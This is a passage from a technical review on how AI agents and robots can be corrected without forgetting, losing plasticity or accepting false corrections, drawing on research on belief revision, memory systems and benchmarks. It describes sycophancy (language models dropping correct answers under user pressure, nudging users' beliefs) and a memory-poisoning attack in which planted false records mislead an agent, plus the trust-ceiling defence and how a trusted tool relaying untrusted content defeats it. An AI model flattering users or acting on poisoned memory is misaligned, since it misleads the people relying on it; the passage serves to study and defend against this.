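Other comparisons support the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of reasoning models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after reinforcement learning. In *TMS* (2026), methods that produced a larger KL divergence from the original model again caused more forgetting. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that this divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. On science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing internal circuits, but the model also learned the new task more slowly.

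The results for self-distillation are less consistent. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, which is related to SDFT and gives the teacher feedback or solutions. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, and compared SDPO with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

SDPO learned faster at first. With a fixed teacher, it raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After training on the other three subjects, the SDPO model had fallen back to 34.4% in mathematics. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

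Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to SDPO's detailed training signal. GRPO rewards or penalises an answer as a whole, whereas SDPO sets a target for every word, including those that reflect habits of phrasing or doubtful steps. If the teacher is updated to follow the student during training, it can pick up the student's bad habits and reinforce them. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed during the sequence. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the score from 34.4% to 55.0%.

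This result shows that a model trained on its own answers can still forget. It does not directly contradict the SDFT results, because Wang and colleagues tested a different method on a different sequence of tasks.

Chen and colleagues compared SDFT with replay on their eight tasks, and the table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues define final accuracy as the average of the eight task scores, but the final accuracy they report does not always match that average, so the table gives both.

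| Method | Reported final accuracy | Average of the eight task scores | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.0 | 57.7 | −13.9 |
| Replay of original examples | 62.6 | 65.5 | −4.3 |
| SDFT | 61.2 | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| Replay of own answers, chosen by task score | 65.5 | 66.1 | −2.3 |
| Replay of own answers, chosen by confidence | 65.1 | 65.1 | −2.1 |

SDFT had the smallest loss on earlier tasks but a lower final accuracy than replay. It scored 27.8 on summarising meetings, where replay of the original examples scored 59.7. The last column measures only what was lost after the model learned each task, so a method that learns a task poorly can lose fewer points. If the averages are right, replaying a model's own answers was hardly more accurate overall than replaying the original examples.

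Existing abilities are harder to protect when a model learns from documents, because documents usually come with no reward or worked example. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on biomedical papers and on news-style articles that contradicted the models' existing knowledge. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and over 25 in mathematics. Neither rewriting the documents in the model's own words nor adding a KL divergence penalty helped much.

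Their own method, DiSC, splits each document at several points. The teacher predicts the next sentence after reading everything before it, and the student learns to make the same prediction without that text. DiSC kept both losses below 5 points and taught the model more of the new material. Ordinary fine-tuning most damaged the abilities the model had gained late in its original training, such as following instructions. Engineers who correct a model with documents should therefore test these abilities first.

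*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that even correct new examples can cause forgetting. If all the examples of a new task share a style, training on that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

### Changing only a few memory slots

The engineers could have avoided forgetting in the three-weight network by changing only the east-wing weight. Raising it from 0 to 50 corrects the prediction for the east door and leaves the prediction for the north door at 20 newtons. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a language model.

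They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each word uses only a few. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, so changing every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting. The method ranks the slots by

$$\text{share of the new text's uses} \times \log\frac{|B|+1}{n+1}$$

where $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and $n$ is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that accounts for 5% of the uses but appears in every batch scores zero. A slot that accounts for 1% of the uses and appears in only nine batches scores 0.046, so the method changes that one.

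Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, changing at most 500 memory slots at each step. Its score on other factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after training all the weights and 71% after training only a common type of adapter called LoRA. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with the memory method as with the other two.

The ordinary text used for the ranking determines what the method protects. If a false claim is common in that text, the slots that hold it will look like general-purpose slots and receive a low score. The trivia test would not detect this, because it measured new learning, not the removal of old mistakes.

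The method also needs memory layers, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and reports fast learning with little forgetting. A different way of ranking slots preserved more old knowledge when the new training signal was weak, so there is still a trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new information.

### When early training harms later learning

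Protecting old knowledge does little to help a network make later corrections if it can no longer learn well. Between 2017 and 2024, four research groups showed that early training can make a network perform worse than one trained from scratch.

Alessandro Achille and colleagues tested whether neural networks have critical periods like the one in children's vision, where sight never fully recovers if doctors remove a cataract too late. They trained image-recognition networks on blurred photographs, then switched to clear ones. Networks that switched early recovered, but those that spent more than a few dozen passes through the data on blurred images stayed less accurate, even after long training on clear ones. Starting with upside-down images did no lasting harm, which suggests that the missing detail caused the damage. The safest remedy is to include detailed, varied data from the beginning.

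Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied warm starts, in which engineers continue training a network when new data arrive. They trained one network on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, and another on the whole set from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network was several percentage points less accurate on new images, even though the first half was a random sample with nothing wrong or unusual in it. The researchers' remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little noise before training continues. This preserves part of what the network has learned while making it more like a new one.

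Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found a primacy bias in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects its own data. In an extreme test, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot take its first 100 steps, then trained it 100,000 times on that experience alone. The agent still could not learn to run after collecting hundreds of thousands of further steps. In another test, a new agent learned quickly from data that a failing agent had collected, so the problem was the failing agent's network rather than its data.

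Their remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. The agent briefly loses its skill, then relearns it from that experience. A reset corrects the agent's mistakes only if the stored experience is accurate, because otherwise the agent relearns them too.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied much longer sequences. *Nature* published a later version in 2024. A network repeatedly learned to tell two new kinds of image apart, such as two breeds of dog. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early pairs to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Each pair was new, so forgetting could not explain the decline.

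Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights helped, especially with a little added noise. They also introduced continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a small fraction of the least-used units with new ones. Each new unit starts with no influence on the output, so adding it does little immediate harm. Networks trained this way seemed able to keep learning indefinitely. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity, which suggests that the nonlinear units in ordinary networks are part of the cause. Linear networks can represent only linear relationships, so they are not a practical substitute.

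### Loss of plasticity in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and images. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a temporary copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

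Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The larger models improved before declining, because the other languages helped them learn Vietnamese. The changes were small; the largest model, for example, improved by little more than 1.5%.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the start of the decline:

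$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to slow. Doubling a model's size multiplies $T$ by about 1.8. The formula predicts that learning begins to slow at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and at about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. This roughly fits earlier findings by Springer and colleagues (2025) that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

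For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula puts the start of the decline at about 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, and engineers still fine-tune it successfully. So if the formula holds at that size, a model that has begun to decline can still be far from unable to learn. The formula may not hold, because an 8-billion-parameter model is 25 times as large as the largest model in the experiment.

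Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also got worse, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause of the decline. One of these models took longer to decline, falling below its first result after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

The cause of the decline remains unknown. In one layer of a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units had become almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped growing early even though the model continued to get worse. Average weight size and changes in the attention layers did not consistently match the decline either. Resetting inactive units may help language models, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test this.

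### Telling the causes apart

If a robot still treats the east door as locked after its network is retrained, the cause may be wrong information, narrow early training data, or units that have lost the ability to learn, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Old logs still call the door locked | Train a fresh network on the same data; it makes the same mistake | Correct the data, including replayed examples |
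| Narrow early data | The robot trained for months on one corridor before seeing the rest of the building | A fresh network trained on all the data does better, mainly on the kinds of case missing at first | Mix varied data in from the start, or reset and retrain |
| Worn-out units | Years of training have left many units almost inactive | A copy of the network learns even an unrelated subject more slowly than an earlier version did | Replace inactive units, or restart from an earlier version |

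Engineers should check the data first, because this takes little work and a reset will not help if the mistake is still in the logs. Training a fresh network is practical for a small robot controller but not for a large language model. For a large model, they can follow the method that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used with Vietnamese and give a saved earlier version and the current one the same small amount of training on a new subject.

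The tests can give mixed results. Long training on narrow data may also leave units inactive, and an earlier version may learn faster only because it retains more knowledge of the new subject. If a fresh network and the old one both learn the correction easily when trained without replay or a penalty, the protection is probably what hinders the correction, and the engineers should check which old examples or weights it is preserving.

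## Refusing false corrections

An agent that is easy to correct is also easy to mislead. Suppose the robot has correctly learned that the east door sticks but is unlocked. A tenant who gave up after one light push then tells it that the door is locked. If the robot believes him, it makes a false correction, replacing a true belief with a false one. It then goes back to using the west stairs, where it will see nothing that could show it the east door is unlocked.

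### Keeping a mistake or giving up a truth

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the door is unlocked, or odds of 9 to 1, and that tenants are right about doors 80% of the time. A tenant denies a true claim 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so by Bayes' rule his denial divides the odds by four. They fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If a second tenant has tried the door independently and also says it is locked, the odds fall to 0.56 to 1, or 36%.

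Given the travel times used earlier (4 minutes through the door if it is unlocked, 15 if it is locked, and 10 for the detour), the robot should try the door if it is at least 45% sure that the door is unlocked. So it should keep its route after one denial and change it after two.

The table shows several rules applied to 1,000 beliefs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Each source is right 80% of the time.

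| Rule for giving up a belief | Truths given up | Mistakes kept | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One source denies it | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Two independent sources both deny it | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Two of three independent sources deny it | 94 | 10 | 104 |
| Three independent sources all deny it | 7 | 49 | 56 |
| Two sources deny it, but the second copies the first | 180 | 20 | 200 |

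Accepting every denial is worse than accepting none, because most of the robot's beliefs were right to begin with. With three sources, dropping a belief after two denials instead of three removes 39 more false beliefs but also 87 more true ones. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error, as when the robot requires denials from two of three sources instead of relying on one.

The total weights both errors equally, but one is often worse than the other. Suppose the robot believes that opening the roof door sets off the fire alarm. If wrongly giving up this belief is 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the robot should keep it until its confidence drops below about 1%. Starting from 90%, that takes five independent denials.

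### Copies and independent witnesses

If the second tenant has only heard about the door from the first, he would repeat the claim whether or not it was true. His message therefore adds no evidence, and the robot should stay at 69%.

The robot often can't tell whether a message is a copy. If it thinks the second denial has a 50% chance of being a copy, it should expect that denial with 60% probability if the door is unlocked (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 90% if it is locked. The odds that the door is unlocked then fall by a third, which leaves a 60% probability that it is unlocked.

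As with the counts in NARS, a list of the original observations behind each report would show which reports are copies. The list should also record how each person checked, because two tenants who have never met can make the same mistake if both pushed lightly. Similarly, two language models trained on much the same text may share a false belief. The robot would learn more from one hard push of its own than from another dozen messages of the same kind.

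### Revision that can reject new information

In AGM revision, the agent always accepts new information and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) recounts the usual criticism that the new information may lack credibility or contradict a deeply entrenched belief. Methods that let the agent reject new information are called non-prioritized revision.

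In one family of these methods, credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set of situations it finds credible, which includes every situation it currently considers possible. It accepts a report that is true in at least one of these situations and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. As *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) explains, an agent willing to accept a claim must also be willing to accept any more general one. For example, if the robot would believe that the door opens with a firm push, it must also be willing to believe that the door opens.

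Two-level revision adds a middle option, in which the agent does not accept the new claim but gives up the beliefs that contradict it. If a moderately credible tenant said the door was locked, the robot would stop assuming it was unlocked but would not record it as locked, so it would have a reason to check.

Ignoring rejected reports entirely causes a problem when denials arrive one at a time. If the robot keeps no record of the first tenant's report, it judges the second tenant's against the same beliefs and rejects that too, although the two together should have lowered its confidence to 36%. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) says only that rejected reports do not change the set of beliefs, so an agent could still remember them in some other way. The robot should log rejected reports with their sources so that it can consider them together later.

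In *Modeling knowledge dynamics in multi-agent systems based on informants* (2012), Tamargo, García and colleagues let the agent decide what to believe based on who supplied each belief. The agent stores every sentence with its informant and ranks the informants by credibility. A conclusion drawn from several beliefs is only as credible as the least credible informant behind them. If the conclusion can be derived in several ways, the most credible derivation counts. When the robot loses trust in a tenant, it changes his entry in the ranking, and everything that depends on him alone becomes less credible.

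An agent that ranks its informants and counts only the best one for each claim ignores agreement among the rest. This protects it from repeated rumours, since ten tenants repeating the same rumour about a door can't outvote the caretaker. But the agent also ignores ten tenants who have each tried the door, even though their agreement should change its mind.

### Weighing reports by their reliability

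An agent that stores probabilities can count independent agreement and still limit how far an unreliable source moves it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this with a memory called Nous. For each attribute, such as a person's employer, Nous keeps a probability for every possible value $v$. When a report with reliability $r$ gives the value $v^*$, the new probabilities are

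$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\times\begin{cases} r & \text{if } v = v^*\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{n-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible values. With two values and $r = 0.8$, this is the calculation for the tenant.

This rule brought no benefit on three conversations from LoCoMo, with 385 questions. When Singh replaced it with one that keeps the newest value, the share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, and a stricter measure of word overlap hardly changed. LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory statements from sources of different quality, and Nous was giving every statement the same reliability anyway.

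Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "I think" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. He wrote 60 scenarios in which a fact changes or somebody misstates it. In the four realistic scenario types, Nous gave the current value 100% of the time. Keeping the newest value scored 67%, and a language model that read all the statements scored 90%. But Singh wrote these scenarios so that confident statements were usually true. In a fifth type, where the false statements were the confident ones, Nous scored 0% and keeping the newest value scored 42%.

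Anyone can write "confirmed", so wording is no defence against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records for an agent to act on later. Singh therefore sets a ceiling according to the channel a report arrives through:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{wording}})$$

With a ceiling on how much each channel is trusted, confident wording can no longer raise a report above that level. In a simulation, four trusted reports supported a true belief and up to 50 reports from an untrusted channel contradicted it. With the ceiling, the false reports never overturned the belief. A majority vote withstood three false reports but always failed against ten, and keeping the newest value failed against one.

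The protection held for ceilings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. With two possible values, the formula leaves the odds unchanged after any number of reports at 0.5, but multiplies them by 1.5 for each report at 0.6. Below 0.5, a report counts against its own claim, so the robot would become surer that the door is unlocked each time an untrusted stranger called it locked. A designer who only wants to ignore such sources can do so by assigning them exactly 0.5.

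The ceiling also blocks true corrections. When accurate corrections came through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, Nous's accuracy dropped from 100% to 54%, and was as low as 21% in the noisiest scenarios.

Singh assigned the ceilings by hand, so the simulation does not show whether an agent could learn which channels deserve trust. The defence also failed completely when a trusted tool passed on false content from an untrusted source and that content received the tool's rating. It worked again when the content kept its original source's rating, but Singh only simulated this and did not build the source tracking a real system would need.

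A source with a reliability of 0.8 can still push a belief arbitrarily far by repeating itself, so the robot can limit each source's total effect instead of the effect of each message. If each tenant can divide the odds by at most four, a tenant's twentieth message about the door leaves the robot's belief at 69%, the same as after his first. The limit should rise if he goes back and tries the door again.

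### Waiting before a change becomes permanent

An agent can also act on a correction before accepting it as true. The robot might take the detour this afternoon, keep "the door is unlocked" and the evidence for it in its records, and decide whether the door is unlocked after pushing it or asking the caretaker. Zhong and colleagues' system similarly holds doubtful statements as hypotheses, and it was less accurate without that stage.

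Waiting helps only if independent evidence can arrive in the meantime. If the robot makes the change permanent after a week without objections, a false claim that nobody checks will become permanent. If it waits for the claim to come up again, a copy of the original claim will count as confirmation. Waiting also prolongs the harm from the old mistake when the correction is true. Waiting is most worthwhile for changes that are hard to reverse, such as retraining the robot's network, since the engineers can put the correction in the model's context until then.

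### Switching off a false loop closure

When a mapping robot thinks it has returned to a known place, it must decide whether to accept the match, called a loop closure, because a false one distorts an accurate map. In 2012 the roboticists Niko Sünderhauf and Peter Protzel proposed giving each loop closure a switch, which the robot sets while it works out its path. Turning the switch off removes the closure but adds a fixed penalty, so that the robot doesn't discard every closure that conflicts with its other data.

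Take the square route of four 10 m legs, and suppose that each leg has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. To close a gap of $d$ metres, the robot has to assume errors in the legs whose total cost is

$$\frac{d^2}{4\times 0.2^2}$$

This comes to 4 for the earlier gap of 0.8 m and 400 for a gap of 8 m. If the penalty for switching off a closure is 10, the robot keeps the first closure and drops the second. With this penalty, the robot rejects any gap above about 1.26 m, including a real return to the start if its wheels had slipped by 1.5 m. Raising the penalty enough to accept that closure would also admit more false ones.

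In Sünderhauf and Protzel's version, the switch can take any value between on and off, and the robot recalculates it as measurements come in. The robot can therefore restore a closure it had rejected if later closures agree with it. Agreement can also mislead the robot. In a building where every floor looks alike, it may confuse the second floor with the third at every corner, and its false closures will all support one another.

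### How language models change their minds

When someone contradicts a language model, its answers depart from Bayes' rule in two opposite ways. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then presented advice from an invented second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. Inventing the second model let the researchers choose both its advice and its stated accuracy. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the others "xx" replaced it.

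| Share of final answers that differed from the first (Gemma 3 12B) | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Contrary advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

The model tended to keep its first answer because it had given that answer itself. When Kumaran and colleagues told it that the answer came from another model, showing the answer made no significant difference to how often the model changed it (33.2% with the answer visible, 31.3% with it hidden).

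With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. In the tenant example, an ideal reasoner drops 21 points, from 90% to 69%, after one denial. A drop 2.58 times as large would end at 36%, which is where an ideal reasoner would be after two independent denials.

A Bayesian should switch answers only if its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Yet when the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 92%. Some of this switching was due to chance, since the model could give different answers to the same question.

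The two biases partly cancel. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden, but 9 points too high when it was visible. Removing only the model's attachment to its visible answer could therefore make it easier to mislead. GPT-4o's confidence was 25 points too low even when it could see its answer. Kumaran and colleagues later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

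These calculations used the models' internal probabilities. An agent that instead asks a model how sure it is may get a worse starting point. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

### Following a user who changes their mind

An assistant that works with someone for months also has to track what that person believes. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests this with 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions, the user changes their mind because of new evidence. In others, there is no new evidence, but the model has an opening to nudge the user towards another view. The benchmark's term for this is drift.

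Seven models from 2024 had to report the user's beliefs after each session. When they could look up earlier sessions, GPT-4o tracked evidence-based changes best, at 0.83 out of 1, but scored 0.61 on resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 on tracking changes and 0.81 on resisting drift. Among the other five models, those that did worse on one score mostly did worse on the other, which doesn't support the trade-off that Myakala and colleagues see across all the models.

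The drift score is also doubtful because its formula, as printed, gives a perfect 1 whenever the user's real belief stays the same, which is the case it is meant to test. A simpler measure takes the share of sessions with evidence in which a model changed its estimate and subtracts the same share for sessions without evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 on this measure and GPT-4o scored 0.42, so both changed their estimates more often when they had evidence.

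### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of the truth. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for avoiding it: pressure alone should not change a model's answer, but a change in the evidence should. A model that ignored everything it was told would meet only the first requirement.

Current models that refuse more false corrections still tend to accept fewer true ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim was wrong in half the cases and corrected a mistake in the rest. The table shows how often two models adopted the claim.

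| Who made the claim | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as trustworthy | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected most claims from trustworthy sources, including true ones. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between sources but adopted nearly every claim. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also lowered adoption of claims from trustworthy sources.

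Shapira and colleagues argue that models defer to users mainly because they give too much weight to any claim in the context, rather than to gain approval. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

Other kinds of pressure can sway a model more than apparent authority does. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports tests of models that also process images, in which the form of the pressure mattered more than its strength. A condition called Statement swayed answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for appeals to authority.

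Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected its own wrong answers when given real evidence fell by at least 48.9 points. Training on both skills together worked better, improving both on three of four datasets for Llama 3.1 but on only one for Qwen3 8B, which had given in least to begin with.

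*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no training. Before the agent reads the user's reply, it writes down its claims, its evidence for them and its confidence in them. It can then compare the user's objection with this record. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest a risk, because a model that can see its earlier answer holds on to it more firmly. The evidence is probably the most useful part of the record, since the agent can check whether the objection answers it.

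## Testing whether a correction has taken hold

A correct answer to one question is weak evidence that a correction has worked. Suppose the robot has accepted that the east door sticks and is not locked. If a tenant asks whether the door is locked, the robot says no. But it may still carry its next parcel up the west stairs, because it retrieves the corrected entry to answer the question and the old route to make the delivery.

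### Seven tests in order

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) sets out several checks for edited language models. If an edit makes a model accept that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also accept the claim when it is reworded, and accept what follows from it, such as the fact that a viper has a brain. Its answers about whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should stay the same. The editing methods did much worse when the researchers made several edits in a row before checking.

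The table shows these checks for the east door, along with two more: a question that assumes the old belief and a task that depends on the new one.

| Test | For the east door | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct question | "Is the east door locked?" | The agent did not store the correction or cannot retrieve it |
| 2. Rewording | "Can I get into the east lobby without a key?" | The correction works only for particular words |
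| 3. Consequences | "How long does a delivery to the east wing take?" | Derived beliefs still rest on the lock |
| 4. Question that presupposes the old belief | "Since the east door is locked, who has the key?" | The agent accepts what the user assumes |
| 5. Behaviour | A parcel for the east wing, with no mention of the door | The correction does not affect planning |
| 6. Knowledge that should not change | The north door, which really is locked, and the wait at the lift | The correction spread too far |
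| 7. Repeat | Tests 1 to 6 again after a month of deliveries or a retraining | Later learning undid the correction |

This order helps engineers find the fault. If the robot passes the first two tests but still gives twelve minutes as the delivery time, it has the new fact, and the engineers should look for the reason its estimate doesn't use it. If it fails the direct question, they should fix that before running the other tests.

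Each test needs a new session. Otherwise, the robot's statement that the door sticks will still be in its context when it plans the delivery, and may remind it. The engineers should also run the tests before the correction, because a robot that already used the east door on some deliveries could pass the fifth test without having learned anything.

A question about the past can show whether the robot has confused a correction with an update. If the door was never locked, the robot should now say that a hard push would have opened it on Monday. If somebody unlocked it on Tuesday, the robot should say that it was locked on Monday. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, include such a question in each of their 100 test cases, along with a similar memory that should not change. Their system made 3 errors in 300 answers. It made 11 when they stopped it from passing changes on to dependent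 memories, but the difference was not statistically significant. They gave the system the links between memories, which an agent would normally have to work out.

An agent may fail a behaviour test for reasons unrelated to the old belief. The robot might take the west stairs because somebody is mopping the east corridor, or its memory system might make it worse at every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes robot experiments that check for the second possibility. They compare performance with an old record kept and with it removed, both when the record conflicts with the current situation and when it doesn't. If keeping the record lowers success only when there is a conflict, the outdated content is probably the cause.

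### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the robot receives 20 parcels for the east wing and uses the east door every time. Its true relapse rate could still be as high as 17%, or about one delivery in six. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which for $n$ trials without a relapse is

$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

If the true relapse rate were 17%, the robot would still complete 20 deliveries without a relapse about 2.5% of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1%, it would need 368 deliveries without a relapse.

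The formula assumes the trials are independent. Asking a language model the same question 20 times may reveal little more than asking once, so the engineers should vary the wording, the parcel, the weather and whatever else is in the context.

### Outdated facts that nobody retracts

Some memory tests are easy because they state the new fact outright. *TEPA* (2026) reports that keeping the latest entry scored 89% on one set of questions about replaced facts, the same as a much more elaborate system.

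STALE, a benchmark that Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, is harder because the user never says that the old fact has changed. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an old remark and a later one that makes it out of date, within up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing makes a remark about another out of date, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. STALE tests only updates, not the correction of beliefs that were always false, because each old remark was true when the user made it.

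Each scenario has three questions, which the researchers ask separately. For the cyclist, they are:

- **Recognising the change:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Resisting a false premise:** Since the user rides every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- **Acting on the change:** What would be a good way to commute this week?

The table shows accuracy in percent, with direct conflicts before each slash and propagated conflicts after it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, by icedreamc.

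| System | Recognises the change | Resists a false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
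| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised 92% of the direct conflicts but resisted the false premise in only 30% of cases. Asking whether a fact is still true prompts a model to look for a change, but most models accepted the old fact when the question assumed it and gave no such prompt.

Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human judges 95.8% of the time. Some of the propagated conflicts are debatable, though. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that the dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on a trip to Arizona, so a careful assistant might ask whether he has moved.

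### Finding both facts and changing neither

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem beat the same model without a memory system. But the plain model had an easier task, because the researchers removed some of the unrelated sessions to fit the conversations in its context. They kept the two remarks that mattered.

When a new remark made an earlier one outdated, LightMem included the old remark among the three entries it recalled in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries for change. It therefore revised the outdated entry in about 2% of all cases, and otherwise usually kept both. Even when LightMem later retrieved the new remark, it failed 56.1% of the questions about whether something had changed, 78.6% of the practical requests and 99.0% of the questions with a false premise.

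Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, resolves the conflict when the new remark arrives. It sorts memories into categories such as health and travel, and searches the remark's category and any others the remark might affect. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. CUPMem answers questions from the memories that are still active and rejects any premise based on one marked as outdated.

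CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving recognition and resistance to false premises. On practical requests in direct conflicts, it reached only 32%, compared with 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. CUPMem may also do less well outside STALE. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes it as a prototype aimed at STALE rather than a general-purpose memory.

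CUPMem also uses a lot of computation. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods on 60 propagated conflicts from STALE, rewritten so that an agent leaves a team and returns after the facts have changed. CUPMem scored 80.6% and used about 2 million tokens per case. TRACE, which checks old memories when the agent returns, scored 58.9% with 500,000 tokens, and the three simpler methods scored at most 33.3% with about 217,000. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the cases were rewritten.

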